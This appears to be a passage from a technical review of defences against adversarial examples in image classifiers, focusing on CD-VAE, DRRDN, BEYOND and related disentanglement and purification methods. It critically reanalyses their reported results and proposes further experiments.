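*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Reconstruction-based Semantic Inconsistency* (2024) also compares an image with its reconstruction, but argues that ContraNet is worse at recognising clean images because it uses the predicted label. It instead bases the comparison on the classifier's internal features, using a feature extractor trained without labels, and claims high detection rates for both clean and attacked images.

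In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on ContraNet, detect attacks without reconstruction. Their detector, BEYOND, makes 50 altered copies of an image by flipping, cropping and changing colours. A separate network, whose features were learned without labels, then processes the image and its copies. BEYOND flags the image if too few copies get the label that the classifier gave the original, or if their features differ too much from the original's. An attacker has to pass both checks, and He and colleagues argue that this requires moving the perturbation in opposite directions.

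BEYOND's AUC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.99 under grey-box attacks, slightly higher than ContraNet's 0.98. Under Orthogonal-PGD, with 5% false alarms, BEYOND did better at a perturbation budget of 0.01, with 88.4% robust accuracy compared with ContraNet's 79.3%, but worse at 8/255, with 13.8% compared with 38.1%. He and colleagues compare BEYOND with the four older detectors that ContraNet had beaten, but not with ContraNet itself. The two tests used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but a grey-box AUC of 0.99 is evidently very little help in predicting how a detector performs once the attacker knows about it.

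## Splitting the image itself into a class part and a remainder

The class-disentangled VAE (CD-VAE) of Yang and colleagues splits an image's pixel values, whereas DRR and ContraNet split an image into codes. A VAE turns the image $x$ into a rough copy $G(x)$, which serves as the semantic factor, and the difference $R(x) = x - G(x)$ serves as the class factor. Both are images of the same size as the original, so any existing method that takes an image can take either one. Yang and colleagues run existing detectors on $R(x)$ and classify attacked images from $G(x)$.

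### How the two networks compete for the image

The VAE trains together with a classifier $D$ that receives only $R(x)$. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) - \gamma \log D(R(x))[y]\right],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{VAE}}$ is the reconstruction error plus $\beta$ times the divergence, and $D(R(x))[y]$ is the probability that $D$ gives to the correct label $y$.

A perfect copy $G(x)$ would leave $R(x)$ blank and give $D$ no information about the image, while a blank $G(x)$ would give $D$ the whole image but make the reconstruction error very large. The classification loss also trains the VAE, so the VAE learns to leave out of $G(x)$ the information most useful to $D$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much reconstruction quality is lost in exchange. Raising $\beta$, the penalty on information in the VAE's code, blurs $G(x)$ and moves detail into $R(x)$, whether or not that detail is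 related to the class.

Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2 and tested CD-VAE on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in 203 classes. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 gave the best compromise between reconstruction and classification on both datasets. With this setting, a classifier trained on $R(x)$ labelled 96.20% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 96.01% for one trained on whole images. In photographs of animals, $R(x)$ mostly showed small regions such as a dog's nose and ears or a parrot's eyes.

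This split meets the first of the three demands, reconstruction, automatically because the two parts always add up to $x$. The classification loss handles sufficiency, but no loss term enforces independence. Yang and colleagues argue that each network acts as an information bottleneck for the other, but subtracting $G(x)$ from $x$ need not remove the information in $G(x)$ from the remainder. Suppose $G(x) = 0.9x$, so that $R(x) = 0.1x$. Then $G(x)$ is a good copy of $x$, and a classifier can multiply $R(x)$ by ten and predict the label, yet both parts contain the whole image. A VAE with a limited code can't do exactly this because it loses fine detail, but coarse shapes and colours can still end up in both parts.

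Semantic information can also leak into the class factor, because $R(x)$ contains all the detail missing from the VAE's blurry reconstruction, including the texture of the grass behind a cow.

### Class information in both parts

Yang and colleagues trained separate classifiers on $x$, $R(x)$ and $G(x)$ and tested each on all three kinds of image. The table gives accuracy at $\gamma = 2$.

| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on $x$ | Tested on $R(x)$ | Tested on $G(x)$ |
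|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $x$ | 96.01% | 92.68% | 18.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | $R(x)$ | 95.81% | 96.20% | 18.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | $G(x)$ | 51.84% | 25.67% | 75.25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | $x$ | 82.53% | 11.17% | 65.26% |
| Restricted ImageNet | $R(x)$ | 63.33% | 82.14% | 5.36% |
| Restricted ImageNet | $G(x)$ | 44.46% | 1.71% | 74.08% |

A classifier trained on $G(x)$ still reaches 75.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. By Fano's inequality, $G(x)$, the supposedly class-free part, contains at least 1.7 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class.

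Yang and colleagues accept that $G(x)$ contains class information but argue that an ordinary classifier doesn't use it, since the classifier trained on $x$ scores only 18.86% on $G(x)$. The low score could also be because blurred images are unfamiliar to that classifier. Networks often do badly on unfamiliar images, even when the images contain useful information.

The ImageNet results more directly contradict Yang and colleagues' case for the defence, which is that ordinary classifiers rely on what $R(x)$ contains and that attacks therefore damage mainly $R(x)$. On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier gets 65.26% on $G(x)$ and only 11.17% on $R(x)$, the reverse of CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues mention this as a single exception, which understates its importance.

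### Where perturbations land

Yang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using PGD with an L∞ budget, then split the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. They compared the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, $\delta = x' - x$, with those of the changes in each part, $\delta_G = G(x') - G(x)$ and $\delta_R = R(x') - R(x)$.

| Classifier under attack | Whole image | Change in $G$ | Change in $R$ |
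|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.60 | 1.11 | 5.42 |
| Adversarially trained | 6.57 | 4.14 | 4.68 |

The pixel values are rescaled to a range about four times wider than the usual 0 to 1, so these figures aren't comparable with L2 budgets elsewhere.

The changes in the two parts add up to $\delta$ exactly, pixel by pixel, but their lengths don't. Someone who walks 3 km east and 4 km north ends up 5 km from the start. In general,

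$$\|\delta\|^2 = \|\delta_G\|^2 + \|\delta_R\|^2 + 2\,\delta_G \cdot \delta_R.$$

For the ordinary classifier, the squared changes in the two parts sum to 30.6, close to the 31.4 for the whole image, so the two changes are nearly at right angles. On restricted ImageNet, $R$ changed more than the whole image did (40.97 against 39.09), which can happen when $\delta_G$ and $\delta_R$ partly cancel.

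$\delta_G$ makes up about 4% of the perturbation's squared length against the ordinary classifier and 40% against the adversarially trained one. Yang and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier uses both parts of the image, so an attacker has to alter both, which is harder.

However, a blurry VAE would produce the first result whatever the attack targeted. If $G$ can't reproduce fine, noise-like patterns, subtraction leaves them in $R$. Attacks on robust classifiers may simply involve smoother patterns, which $G$ can reproduce. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, because if it also fell mainly in $R$, the measurement would reflect the VAE more than the attacks.

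The perturbations in these tests also came from an attacker who ignored CD-VAE, so the tests don't show where an attacker who knows about the split would put the changes. Researchers also disagree about which part perturbations change. *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations* (2021), which splits codes instead of pixels, assumes the opposite, that perturbations change the class-irrelevant part.

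### Three detection scores

If attacks mainly disturb $R(x)$, a detector should find them more easily there. Yang and colleagues tested this with three existing scores that all use features $f(x)$, the numbers that an inner layer of a classifier computes from an image.

*Kernel density* measures how closely clean training images surround an input. With $n$ such images $x_i$ and a width $h$ chosen by the designer, a common form is

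$$K(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x) - f(x_i)\|^2}{h^2}\right).$$

A nearby training image adds almost $1/n$ and a distant one adds almost nothing, so a low total is suspicious.

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) estimates in how many directions an input's neighbours spread out. On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it, and in a solid it multiplies the number by eight. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest clean images, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

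$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

A high value is suspicious. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the method assumes adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions scattered densely through the feature space.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input is from the nearest class centre, taking into account how much each feature normally varies. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the score

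$$M_\ell(x) = \max_y \; -\left(f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,y}\right)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \left(f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,y}\right)$$

at each layer $\ell$, where $\mu_{\ell,y}$ is the average feature vector of class $y$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance matrix that all classes share. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, a deviation of 0.3 counts as much as a deviation of 3 in a feature whose standard deviation is 1. A logistic regression then learns how much weight each layer should get, as *Igeood* (2022) describes. It needs examples of both normal and abnormal inputs, so a detector of this kind has already been exposed to some attack.

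The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. TNR is the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95%.

| Score | TNR on $x$ | AUC on $x$ | TNR on $R(x)$ | AUC on $R(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 73.1% | 0.946 | 96.6% | 0.993 |
| LID | 71.5% | 0.932 | 87.5% | 0.976 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.2% | 0.954 | 99.1% | 0.998 |

Yang and colleagues tried five attacks on each of the two datasets, and the true negative rate was higher on $R(x)$ than on $x$ in all 30 comparisons. The largest gain was for kernel density against FGSM on restricted ImageNet, from 8.76% to 99.40%. The detectors also worked against attacks they were not trained on. Trained only on FGSM examples, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC above 0.99 on $R(x)$ against the four other attacks, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 on $x$.

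### The compared detectors faced different attacks

The paired figures come from different adversarial images. The detectors on $x$ took their features from an ordinary classifier, which the attacks targeted. The detectors on $R(x)$ took theirs from $D$, the classifier trained on $R(x)$, and the attacks targeted $D$. Each row therefore compares two complete systems, each under an attack on its own classifier.

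That would be a fair test for someone choosing between the two systems. It does not show that replacing $x$ with $R(x)$ improves detection for a classifier already in use, which is what Yang and colleagues present the method as doing. The classifier, the detector's input and the attacked images all changed together, and any of them could account for the gain. An attack on $D$ is also an attack on $R(x)$, so it's unsurprising that the traces are easy to find there.

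Yang and colleagues' plot of performance against $\gamma$ does use attacks on the ordinary classifier. On restricted ImageNet, its axis for detection accuracy goes up only to 75%, although the detectors in the main comparison were nearly perfect against PGD with an L∞ budget. They don't define this accuracy, so the two results may not be comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the main comparison. The iterative attacks in that comparison also ran for only five steps.

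### Detection when the attacker knows the detector

Yang and colleagues ran a white-box test on CIFAR-10 using a version of PGD that raises the classification loss while lowering the Mahalanobis distance. Under an L∞ budget, the detector on $R(x)$ had an AUC of 0.907 and a true negative rate of 59.25% at a true positive rate of 95%, compared with 0.776 and 27.64% for the detector on $x$. Under an L2 budget, the detector on $R(x)$ did much better, with an AUC of 0.977 and a true negative rate of 87.97%.

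The 59.25% is probably the share of attacks the detector catches when it passes 95% of clean images. Yang and colleagues don't say whether attacked or clean images count as positive, but the logistic regression in the Mahalanobis method assigns 1 to normal inputs, which suggests that clean images do. If attacked images count as positive instead, the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags about 41% of clean images.

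Tramèr's bound gives the same answer under either reading, because it only uses the sum of the two error rates. For the attacks that ignored the detector, the Mahalanobis result on $R(x)$ implies a classifier with

$$1 - 0.05 - 0.009 - 0.038 \approx 0.90$$

robust accuracy at half the budget, 4/255, where 0.038 is the clean error of the classifier trained on $R(x)$. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79%. The white-box result implies only about 50%, if it used the same budget of 8/255, and is therefore much easier to believe.

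Tramèr's survey included the original papers behind all three scores, and the results claimed in each implied a more robust classifier than the best one known. For example, the robustness claimed for the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best known classifier had 59%.

### Classifying the remainder

The second use of CD-VAE is to discard $R(x')$ and classify $G(x')$, assuming the attack damaged mainly the discarded part. This purifies the image without training on adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues tested it in a grey-box setting, with 100-step attacks on an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.81% on clean images and 77.05% under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

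This defence works only if some class information leaks into $G(x)$. If the split were perfect, accuracy would be 10%, which is chance level. Yang and colleagues therefore chose $\gamma = 0.002$ for CIFAR-10, a thousandth of the value used in the leakage test. With so little weight on classification, $G$ is probably close to an ordinary VAE, and much of the protection may come from blurring away fine perturbations.

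The results under StAdv fit this explanation. StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. This bends shapes smoothly, and a VAE can reproduce bent shapes. The defence kept only 19.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.75% on restricted ImageNet.

On restricted ImageNet, the defence had an accuracy of 65.26% on clean images and 52.48% under the L∞ attack. The ordinary classifier also scored 65.26% on $G(x)$ in the leakage test, although Yang and colleagues give $\gamma$ as 0.2 for the defence and 2 for the leakage test. One of the two settings may be a mistake.

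The grey-box comparison on CIFAR-10 probably exaggerates how far CD-VAE outperforms adversarially trained classifiers, one of which is listed with 51.7% under the L∞ attack. CD-VAE faced attacks made for a different classifier, while the adversarially trained classifiers probably faced attacks aimed directly at them. Their StAdv results match, to the decimal, the white-box results that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) report in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*.

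That is a large advantage, because attacks on an undefended network tend to transfer poorly to an adversarially trained one. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) found a PGD-trained network fairly resistant to attacks built for other CIFAR-10 models. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found that iterative attacks transferred strongly only between two undefended networks or between two defended ones. Under the grey-box attacks used on CD-VAE, the adversarially trained classifier might have kept much of its 86.8% clean accuracy and could well have scored above 77.05%.

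HGD, a network that learns from adversarial examples to remove perturbations, is a fairer comparison because, like CD-VAE, it cleans images before classification. Its accuracy was 75.93% under the L∞ attack, about one point lower than CD-VAE's, and 23.04% under StAdv, nearly four points higher. These results contradict Yang and colleagues' claim that CD-VAE is consistently better, but CD-VAE did about as well without using any adversarial examples.

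### The modified training, step by step

When the attacker can also see the cleaning network, HGD's accuracy falls to 0.0% under L∞ attacks. To withstand such an attacker, Yang and colleagues combine CD-VAE with adversarial training. One classifier, $D_G$, receives $G(x)$ and makes the final decision, while a second, $D$, still receives $R(x)$.

1. Training starts from a CD-VAE that has already learned to split clean images.
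2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, an attack searches for a perturbation within the budget that makes $D_G(G(x + \delta))$ give the wrong answer. It works through the VAE and the classifier together.
3. Training uses the attacked image $x'$ only if the attack came close to succeeding or did succeed, meaning that the probability of the correct class exceeds that of the most probable wrong class $\hat{y}$ by no more than a margin $c$.
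4. $D_G$ learns to predict the correct class from $G(x')$.
5. $D$ learns to predict the *wrong* class $\hat{y}$ from $R(x')$.
6. The VAE still has to reconstruct $x'$, and the original objective continues on clean images.

The classification loss for attacked images is therefore

$$-\log D_G(G(x'))[y] - \log D(R(x'))[\hat{y}].$$

Suppose an attack makes a car look like a truck to $D_G$. The first term trains the VAE to keep evidence of the car in $G(x')$. The second trains it to keep traces of the truck out of $G(x')$, so that they end up in $R(x')$. On clean images, $R(x)$ still has to identify the true class, but on attacked images, $R(x')$ should reveal the attacker's false class.

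Labelling a new image requires only the VAE and $D_G$, so the finished defence is an autoencoder followed by a classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute its robustness to the second term, but they don't compare it with the same system trained on the first term alone. That comparison would show whether sending the false class to $R$ helps, or whether ordinary adversarial training of the whole chain would work as well.

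### Results under white-box attacks

The table compares the version trained on L∞ attacks with three other forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The L∞ and L2 columns use AutoAttack with budgets of 8/255 and 1. JPEG attacks alter an image's frequency components, and ReColor changes its colours. The last column averages the four attacks other than L∞.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | ReColor | StAdv | Mean without L∞ |
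|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 30.2% | 54.5% | 4.8% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 60.3% | 53.5% | 7.8% | 42.4% |
| Perceptual | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 48.7% | 71.0% | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CD-VAE, L∞ | 81.2% | 40.5% | 43.1% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 27.4% | 51.4% |

CD-VAE is 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary adversarial training under the L∞ attack and 5.6 points less accurate on clean images. But its average accuracy under attack types not used in training is 51.4%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Someone who can't predict the type of attack might therefore prefer CD-VAE.

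Adversarial training on L2 attacks also achieves much of the gain, without splitting the image. It scores within five points of CD-VAE on L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, and does better on L2. Its average in the table includes L2 attacks, the type it was trained on. CD-VAE's clear advantage is on recoloured and spatially distorted images.

*Perceptual adversarial training*, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, limits perturbations by how much they change the inner activations of a neural network. In a large study, this measure corresponded well to what people noticed. The method comes closer to CD-VAE overall, with an average only 1.1 points lower, although Yang and colleagues describe the margin as large. Without the JPEG attack, CD-VAE loses its lead, averaging 47.9% over the remaining three attacks compared with 50.8% for perceptual training.

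An average also doesn't show how many images are classified correctly under every attack, which matters if the attacker can choose the method. Laidlaw and colleagues report this stricter measure, called union accuracy. It was 1.0% for ordinary adversarial training with L∞ attacks and 21.9% for the version of perceptual training in the table. Another version reached 27.8%, though with only 71.6% accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues don't report union accuracy for CD-VAE, but it can't exceed 27.4%, the model's accuracy against StAdv alone.

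### No independent re-evaluation

Outside researchers do not appear to have published an attack designed for CD-VAE. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested came out before it, and Tramèr's survey of detectors did not include it. AutoAttack is a much better test than the five-step attacks used for the detectors, but its settings are fixed. If CD-VAE draws its code at random when it classifies an image, the noise may keep AutoAttack from finding perturbations that work, a problem the deep Bayes classifier also posed. Running AutoAttack while averaging over many codes at each step, or with the VAE's mean code, would show whether 40.5% holds.

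Ordinary adversarial training has since improved a great deal against L∞ attacks. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *CausalDiff* (2024), the best adversarially trained classifier had 93.4% accuracy on clean images and 70.9% under L∞ AutoAttack, but only 2.9% under StAdv. That is slightly less than the older classifier in the table above, so the weakness that CD-VAE's modified training partly corrected remained.

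## Separating class features from traces of the attack

CD-VAE's modified training moves the attacker's false class into one part of the image and keeps the true class in the other. *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations* (2021) proposes the Deep Robust Representation Disentanglement Network (DRRDN), which applies a similar separation to an image's features. The network is trained on clean and attacked images, and it splits the features into a class-specific part, which determines the label, and a class-irrelevant part, which shows whether the image was attacked.

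The paper's explanation of adversarial examples seems to contradict both DRR and CD-VAE. It assumes that a perturbation changes the class-irrelevant part, and that an ordinary classifier fails because it uses both parts mixed together.

### DRRDN's networks and losses

An encoder $g$ turns the image into a feature vector $z = g(x)$. Two small networks then extract the class-specific code $z_s$ and the class-irrelevant code $z_i$ from $z$. A classifier $c_s$ predicts the label from $z_s$, and a discriminator $c_i$ estimates whether a code comes from a clean or an attacked image. A decoder rebuilds $z$, rather than the image, from the two codes. Training minimises

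$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + L_{\mathrm{BC}} + L_{\mathrm{ADV}} + L_{\mathrm{ENT}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{MI}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{REC}}.$$

- $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy of $c_s$ for the true label, on clean and attacked images.
- $L_{\mathrm{BC}}$ trains $c_i$ to tell clean from attacked images using either code. It also trains the network that produces $z_i$, so $z_i$ has to record the attack.
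- $L_{\mathrm{ADV}}$ trains the network that produces $z_s$ to fool $c_i$, which should remove traces of the attack from $z_s$.
- $L_{\mathrm{ENT}}$ rewards a $z_i$ that leaves $c_s$ undecided about the class.
- $L_{\mathrm{MI}}$ is an estimate of the mutual information between the codes, computed with MINE.
- $L_{\mathrm{REC}}$ is the squared error in rebuilding $z$.

The finished classifier uses only the encoder, $z_s$ and $c_s$. It does no search or random sampling, so gradient attacks can compute gradients through it directly. This makes its robustness figures easier to trust than those of ABS or the deep Bayes classifiers.

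The paper also proves that, with the best possible discriminator, $L_{\mathrm{ADV}}$ is lowest when $z_s$ has the same distribution for clean and attacked images. It concludes that this should narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy. However, equal distributions don't guarantee correct labels. If half the images show cats and half show dogs, an attack that swaps the codes of cats and dogs leaves the distribution of $z_s$ unchanged but makes every label wrong. Only $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, which is adversarial training with clean images added, prevents this.

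### Robust accuracy beside adversarial training

The tests used MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). DRRDN trained on PGD examples made with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. In the tests, PGD and CW ran for 100 steps. The table compares DRRDN with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image.

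| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD | MNIST CW | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 37.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.5% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 86.5% | 55.9% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES | 99.5% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 84.7% | 60.3% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| DRRDN | 99.6% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 85.8% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 51.3% |

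DRRDN did better than TRADES in every column, but by only one to three points on CIFAR-10. The gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD was 33.6 points for DRRDN and 34.3 for TRADES, so DRRDN barely reduced the trade-off it was designed to reduce.

DRRDN's lead might disappear against a stronger baseline. Yang and colleagues list a TRADES classifier with 84.9% clean accuracy and 52.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The latter is slightly higher than DRRDN's 51.3% under CW, even though AutoAttack is usually the harder test. The two classifiers may use different networks, so this isn't a direct comparison. DRRDN's evaluation did not include AutoAttack or any attack outside L∞.

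The paper also tested attacks built on one network and applied to another. PGD examples made for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 86.5% to 79.6%, and lowered DRRDN's from 85.8% to 82.7%. Both networks did better than CD-VAE, which scored 77.05% in its grey-box test, although CD-VAE faced attacks with more steps. This supports the suspicion that CD-VAE's comparison was unfair to adversarial training.

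### Swapping clean and attacked codes

DRRDN's split was tested by combining codes from clean and attacked MNIST images and rebuilding features from each combination. An ordinary model's classifier, fine-tuned on such combinations, then classified the rebuilt features.

| Class-specific code | Class-irrelevant code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 99.31% |
| Attacked | Clean | 99.02% |
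| Clean | Attacked | 95.82% |
| Attacked | Attacked | 95.01% |

Replacing the class-irrelevant code with an attacked one caused a 3.5-point drop, while replacing the class-specific code caused a drop of only 0.3 points. This fits the claim that the trace of the attack is in $z_i$.

But the 99.02% accuracy in the second row is suspiciously high. DRRDN itself, which classifies from $z_s$ alone, had only 97.6% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 96.8% under 100-step PGD. The added clean $z_i$ may contain class information that helped correct the errors, or the attack may have exploited weaknesses specific to $c_s$ that the other classifier did not share. A new probe trained on $z_i$ could help tell which, but the paper offers only two-dimensional plots, in which $z_i$ does not cluster by class.

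The ablation, also on MNIST, doesn't show how much the split contributes either. Removing the mutual information term lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and removing reconstruction lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4. The ablation did not include a run without the discriminator, which separates traces of the attack from the class.

### Robust and vulnerable codes for each class

*Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hwang and Shin, 2019) gives each class its own VAE, as ABS does, but each VAE has two codes. The VAE for 3s, for example, uses a robust code to reconstruct genuine 3s and a vulnerable code to reconstruct attacked images that pass for 3s. A penalty applies if an attacked image is probable under the robust code or a clean image is probable under the vulnerable code.

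During training, an adaptive attack alters images of other digits until the VAE accepts them as 3s. The VAE then learns to assign these images to the vulnerable code, and the two steps repeat until the attack fails. To label a new image, the system picks the class whose robust code makes the image most probable. It flags the image if that class's vulnerable code also makes it unusually probable.

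The AUC against attacks made for a separate classifier was 0.96–0.99 on MNIST and on five classes of Fashion-MNIST. In a white-box test, an adaptive CW attack succeeded on 28–32% of MNIST images and 18–19% of Fashion-MNIST images. The MNIST perturbations had an average L2 size of about 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is more than twice the median size that fooled ABS.

These success rates probably understate the danger, because Joe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image scored better than the *average* clean image on both codes. Roughly half of all clean images might fail each condition, so a detector with these thresholds would be unusable, and a looser one would let more attacks through. They also argue that successful attacks change what the image shows. Their pictures support this, but in the MNIST examples the attack could change each pixel by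 up to 0.5, the same excessive budget as in the original deep Bayes tests.

### Two predictions from one image

Wang and colleagues' method needs no decoder because both of its codes are trained to predict a class. If an attack makes a classifier label a cat as a dog, the robust code is trained to predict "cat" from the attacked image and the non-robust code is trained to predict "dog". On clean images, both are trained to predict the true class. CD-VAE's modified training later used the same pair of labels.

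The stronger version of the method had 94.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when it combined both codes, one point below ordinary training. It had 39.9% accuracy under an L∞ attack when it used only the robust code, the same as adversarial training.

Detection worked less well. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, checking whether the two predictions differed was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The codes' accuracies on clean images imply that their predictions differ on about 5% to 18% of those images. The method therefore caught only about 43% to 56% of attacks, even though the attacks did not target the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that makes both codes predict the same wrong class.

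### Giving the perturbation its own code

*Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) separates the perturbation from everything else in the image. One network, the purifier, encodes an attacked image and decodes a clean version. A second network has to rebuild the attacked image from the purifier's code and a code of its own. Since the purifier's code should describe only the clean image, the second code has to supply the perturbation. Class and semantics stay together in the purifier's code.

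The training attacks push the image's features in a pre-trained network as far as possible from their original values, so they need no labels. After training, only the purifier is used. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an L∞ budget of 16/255, the average error rate under attacks made for a group of other networks was 14.9%, compared with 21.0% for the next best purifier. The abstract describes this result as a reduction from 61.7%, but that is the error rate with another defence, which increases the image's resolution, not with an undefended classifier.

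In a white-box test on 50,000 images, accuracy was 71.3% with the defence, compared with 0.7% without it and 81.4% on clean images. The test is weak because Bai and colleagues added random noise to the defence and ran the attack for only ten steps, too few to average out the noise well. They also used a targeted attack, which is harder because it has to make the classifier output one particular wrong class. HGD, an earlier purifier, lost all its accuracy once the attacker could see it.

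### Why the three claims can all be true

Zhang and colleagues describe DRR's class factor as vulnerable to perturbation and its semantic factor as robust. In CD-VAE's measurements, most of the perturbation is in the class part, but DRRDN assigns the trace of the attack to the class-irrelevant part. An artificial example shows how all three descriptions can be true of the same attack.

Suppose images have two features, $a$ and $b$, and belong to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Clean images have $a = y$ and $b = 0.1y$. An ordinary classifier computes $a + 20b$ and outputs the sign. For a clean image with $y = +1$, the score is 3. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 lowers $a$ to 0.8 and $b$ to −0.1, and the score becomes −1.2.

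DRR takes its class factor from the classifier's score, which any successful attack has to change. Here it went from 3 to −1.2.

DRRDN could use the sign of $a$ as its class-specific code, since the attack leaves it unchanged. It could use the product $ab$ as the other code. This product is 0.1 for clean images of both classes and −0.08 for attacked images of both classes, so it distinguishes attacked images from clean ones but not one class from the other. Together, the two codes determine $a$ and $b$ exactly.

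CD-VAE measures the size of the changes. Both features changed by 0.2, yet $b$ caused 4 points of the score's 4.2-point drop. The part that changes most may therefore not be the part that causes the error.

### How training and the choice of victim move the trace

DRRDN's losses explicitly train $z_i$ to encode attacks and the class-specific code $z_s$ to exclude them, so finding traces of an attack in $z_i$ mainly shows that the training worked. But it worked only in part, since DRRDN computes its label from $z_s$ alone, and any attack that changes the label must therefore have changed $z_s$. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered DRRDN's accuracy by 33.6 points, so $z_s$ changed enough to give a wrong label for at least a third of the images. For successful attacks on DRRDN itself, the class factor is just as vulnerable as in DRR.

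CD-VAE's results also depend on which classifier is attacked, since far more of the perturbation fell in the semantic part when the classifier was adversarially trained. Yang and colleagues expect that if a classifier uses only the semantic part, a white-box attack on it will distort mainly that part.

How easily attacked images can be told apart from clean ones also depends on the layer. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) describes how a small input error grows as it passes through the network. In MNIST classifiers, *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) found that PGD examples separated from clean images in earlier layers than examples from three other attacks, which began to separate only towards the final layer. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*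 (2020) found that clean and attacked representations overlapped before training with its method and separated afterwards. DRR uses the final scores, CD-VAE uses pixels and DRRDN uses features trained on attacks, so there is little reason to expect them to find the trace in the same place.

### Where a disagreement remains

The claims do conflict about why ordinary classifiers fail. In the artificial example, the error was caused by $b$, which predicts the class of clean images perfectly. DRRDN's split would therefore work, but its explanation that class-irrelevant information misleads the classifier would be wrong.

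Experiments on real images also suggest that attacks can change class information. Joe and colleagues trained a classifier only on attacked images, using the attacker's false labels. With CW attacks, it correctly labelled 98% of clean MNIST images and 78% of clean clothing images. Ilyas and colleagues independently found the same effect. But when Joe and colleagues used FGSM, the classifier correctly labelled only 37% of clean MNIST images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some attacks exploit only blind spots in one network's weights, and DRRDN's explanation may fit those attacks better.

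DRRDN's swap test can't distinguish class features from traces of the attack. In the artificial example, combining a clean sign of $a$ with an attacked $ab$ gives $b = -0.1$ and a wrong label, while combining an attacked sign with a clean $ab$ gives the right label. This matches the pattern reported for DRRDN, even though the attack in the example worked through a feature that predicts the class.

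### An experiment to decide it

To find out whether the location of the trace depends on the victim, researchers could train one CD-VAE on clean CIFAR-10 images and leave it fixed. They would then attack four classifiers with the same budget: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, one that uses only the class part $R(x)$ and one that uses only the semantic part $G(x)$. Since the two parts add up to the image, each victim could also classify

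$$G(x) + R(x') = x + \delta_R \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(x') + R(x) = x + \delta_G,$$

which would show which part of the perturbation changes the label, regardless of size. Random noise of the same size would serve as a control. If the harmful change followed the victim from one part to the other, the claims about location would not conflict. CD-VAE's results for ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers suggest that it would.

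Testing DRRDN's explanation requires an ordinary classifier with a frozen encoder, so that training can't move the trace. Researchers would attack each image towards a randomly chosen class, making the target independent of what the image shows. They would then train a new classifier to predict the target from the attacked images' features and test it on the features of clean images.

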